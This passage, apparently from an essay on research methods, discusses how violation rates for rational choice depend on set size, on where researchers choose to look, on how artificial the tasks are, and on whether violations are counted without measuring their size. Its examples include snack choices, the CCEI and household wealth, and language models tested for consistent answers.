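A violation rate also depends on how many choices researchers check at once. In the snack data, the share of sets that violated a single scale rose from 42% to 99% as the sets grew from three snacks to five, although the people and their choices were the same. Someone who makes 50 choices also has more chances to contradict themselves than someone who makes 25. The Berkeley participants made 50 and still scored higher than the Dutch panel, so the number of choices can't explain that difference.

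Researchers also tend to look where they expect to find problems. The older Allais studies concentrated on gambles that produce the effect, and researchers began the studies of Twitter and Facebook suspecting that engagement misleads. Neither set of studies is a random sample of the inferences that companies or scientists make.

Artificial tasks could raise or lower the rates. The language models had to answer with a single letter or number, and might have been more consistent if they had been able to reason first. People may be careless when only a few euros are at stake, but they may also find a simple choice between two accounts easier than managing their savings. Choi and colleagues found that households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on the CCEI had 15 to 19% more wealth, after accounting for income and education. This suggests the experiment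 measured something that matters outside it, although the study can't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer.

Many tests also count violations without measuring their size. In the study of moral choices, a shift from 49% to 51% in the probability a model gave one answer could turn a ranking into a cycle, but the reversal would matter very little if the two wrongs were about equally bad. The field studies, by contrast, report average differences but not the number of wrong inferences. A gap of 0.18 standard deviations could mean that the algorithm slightly overrated most political tweets, or that it was right about most and badly wrong about a few.
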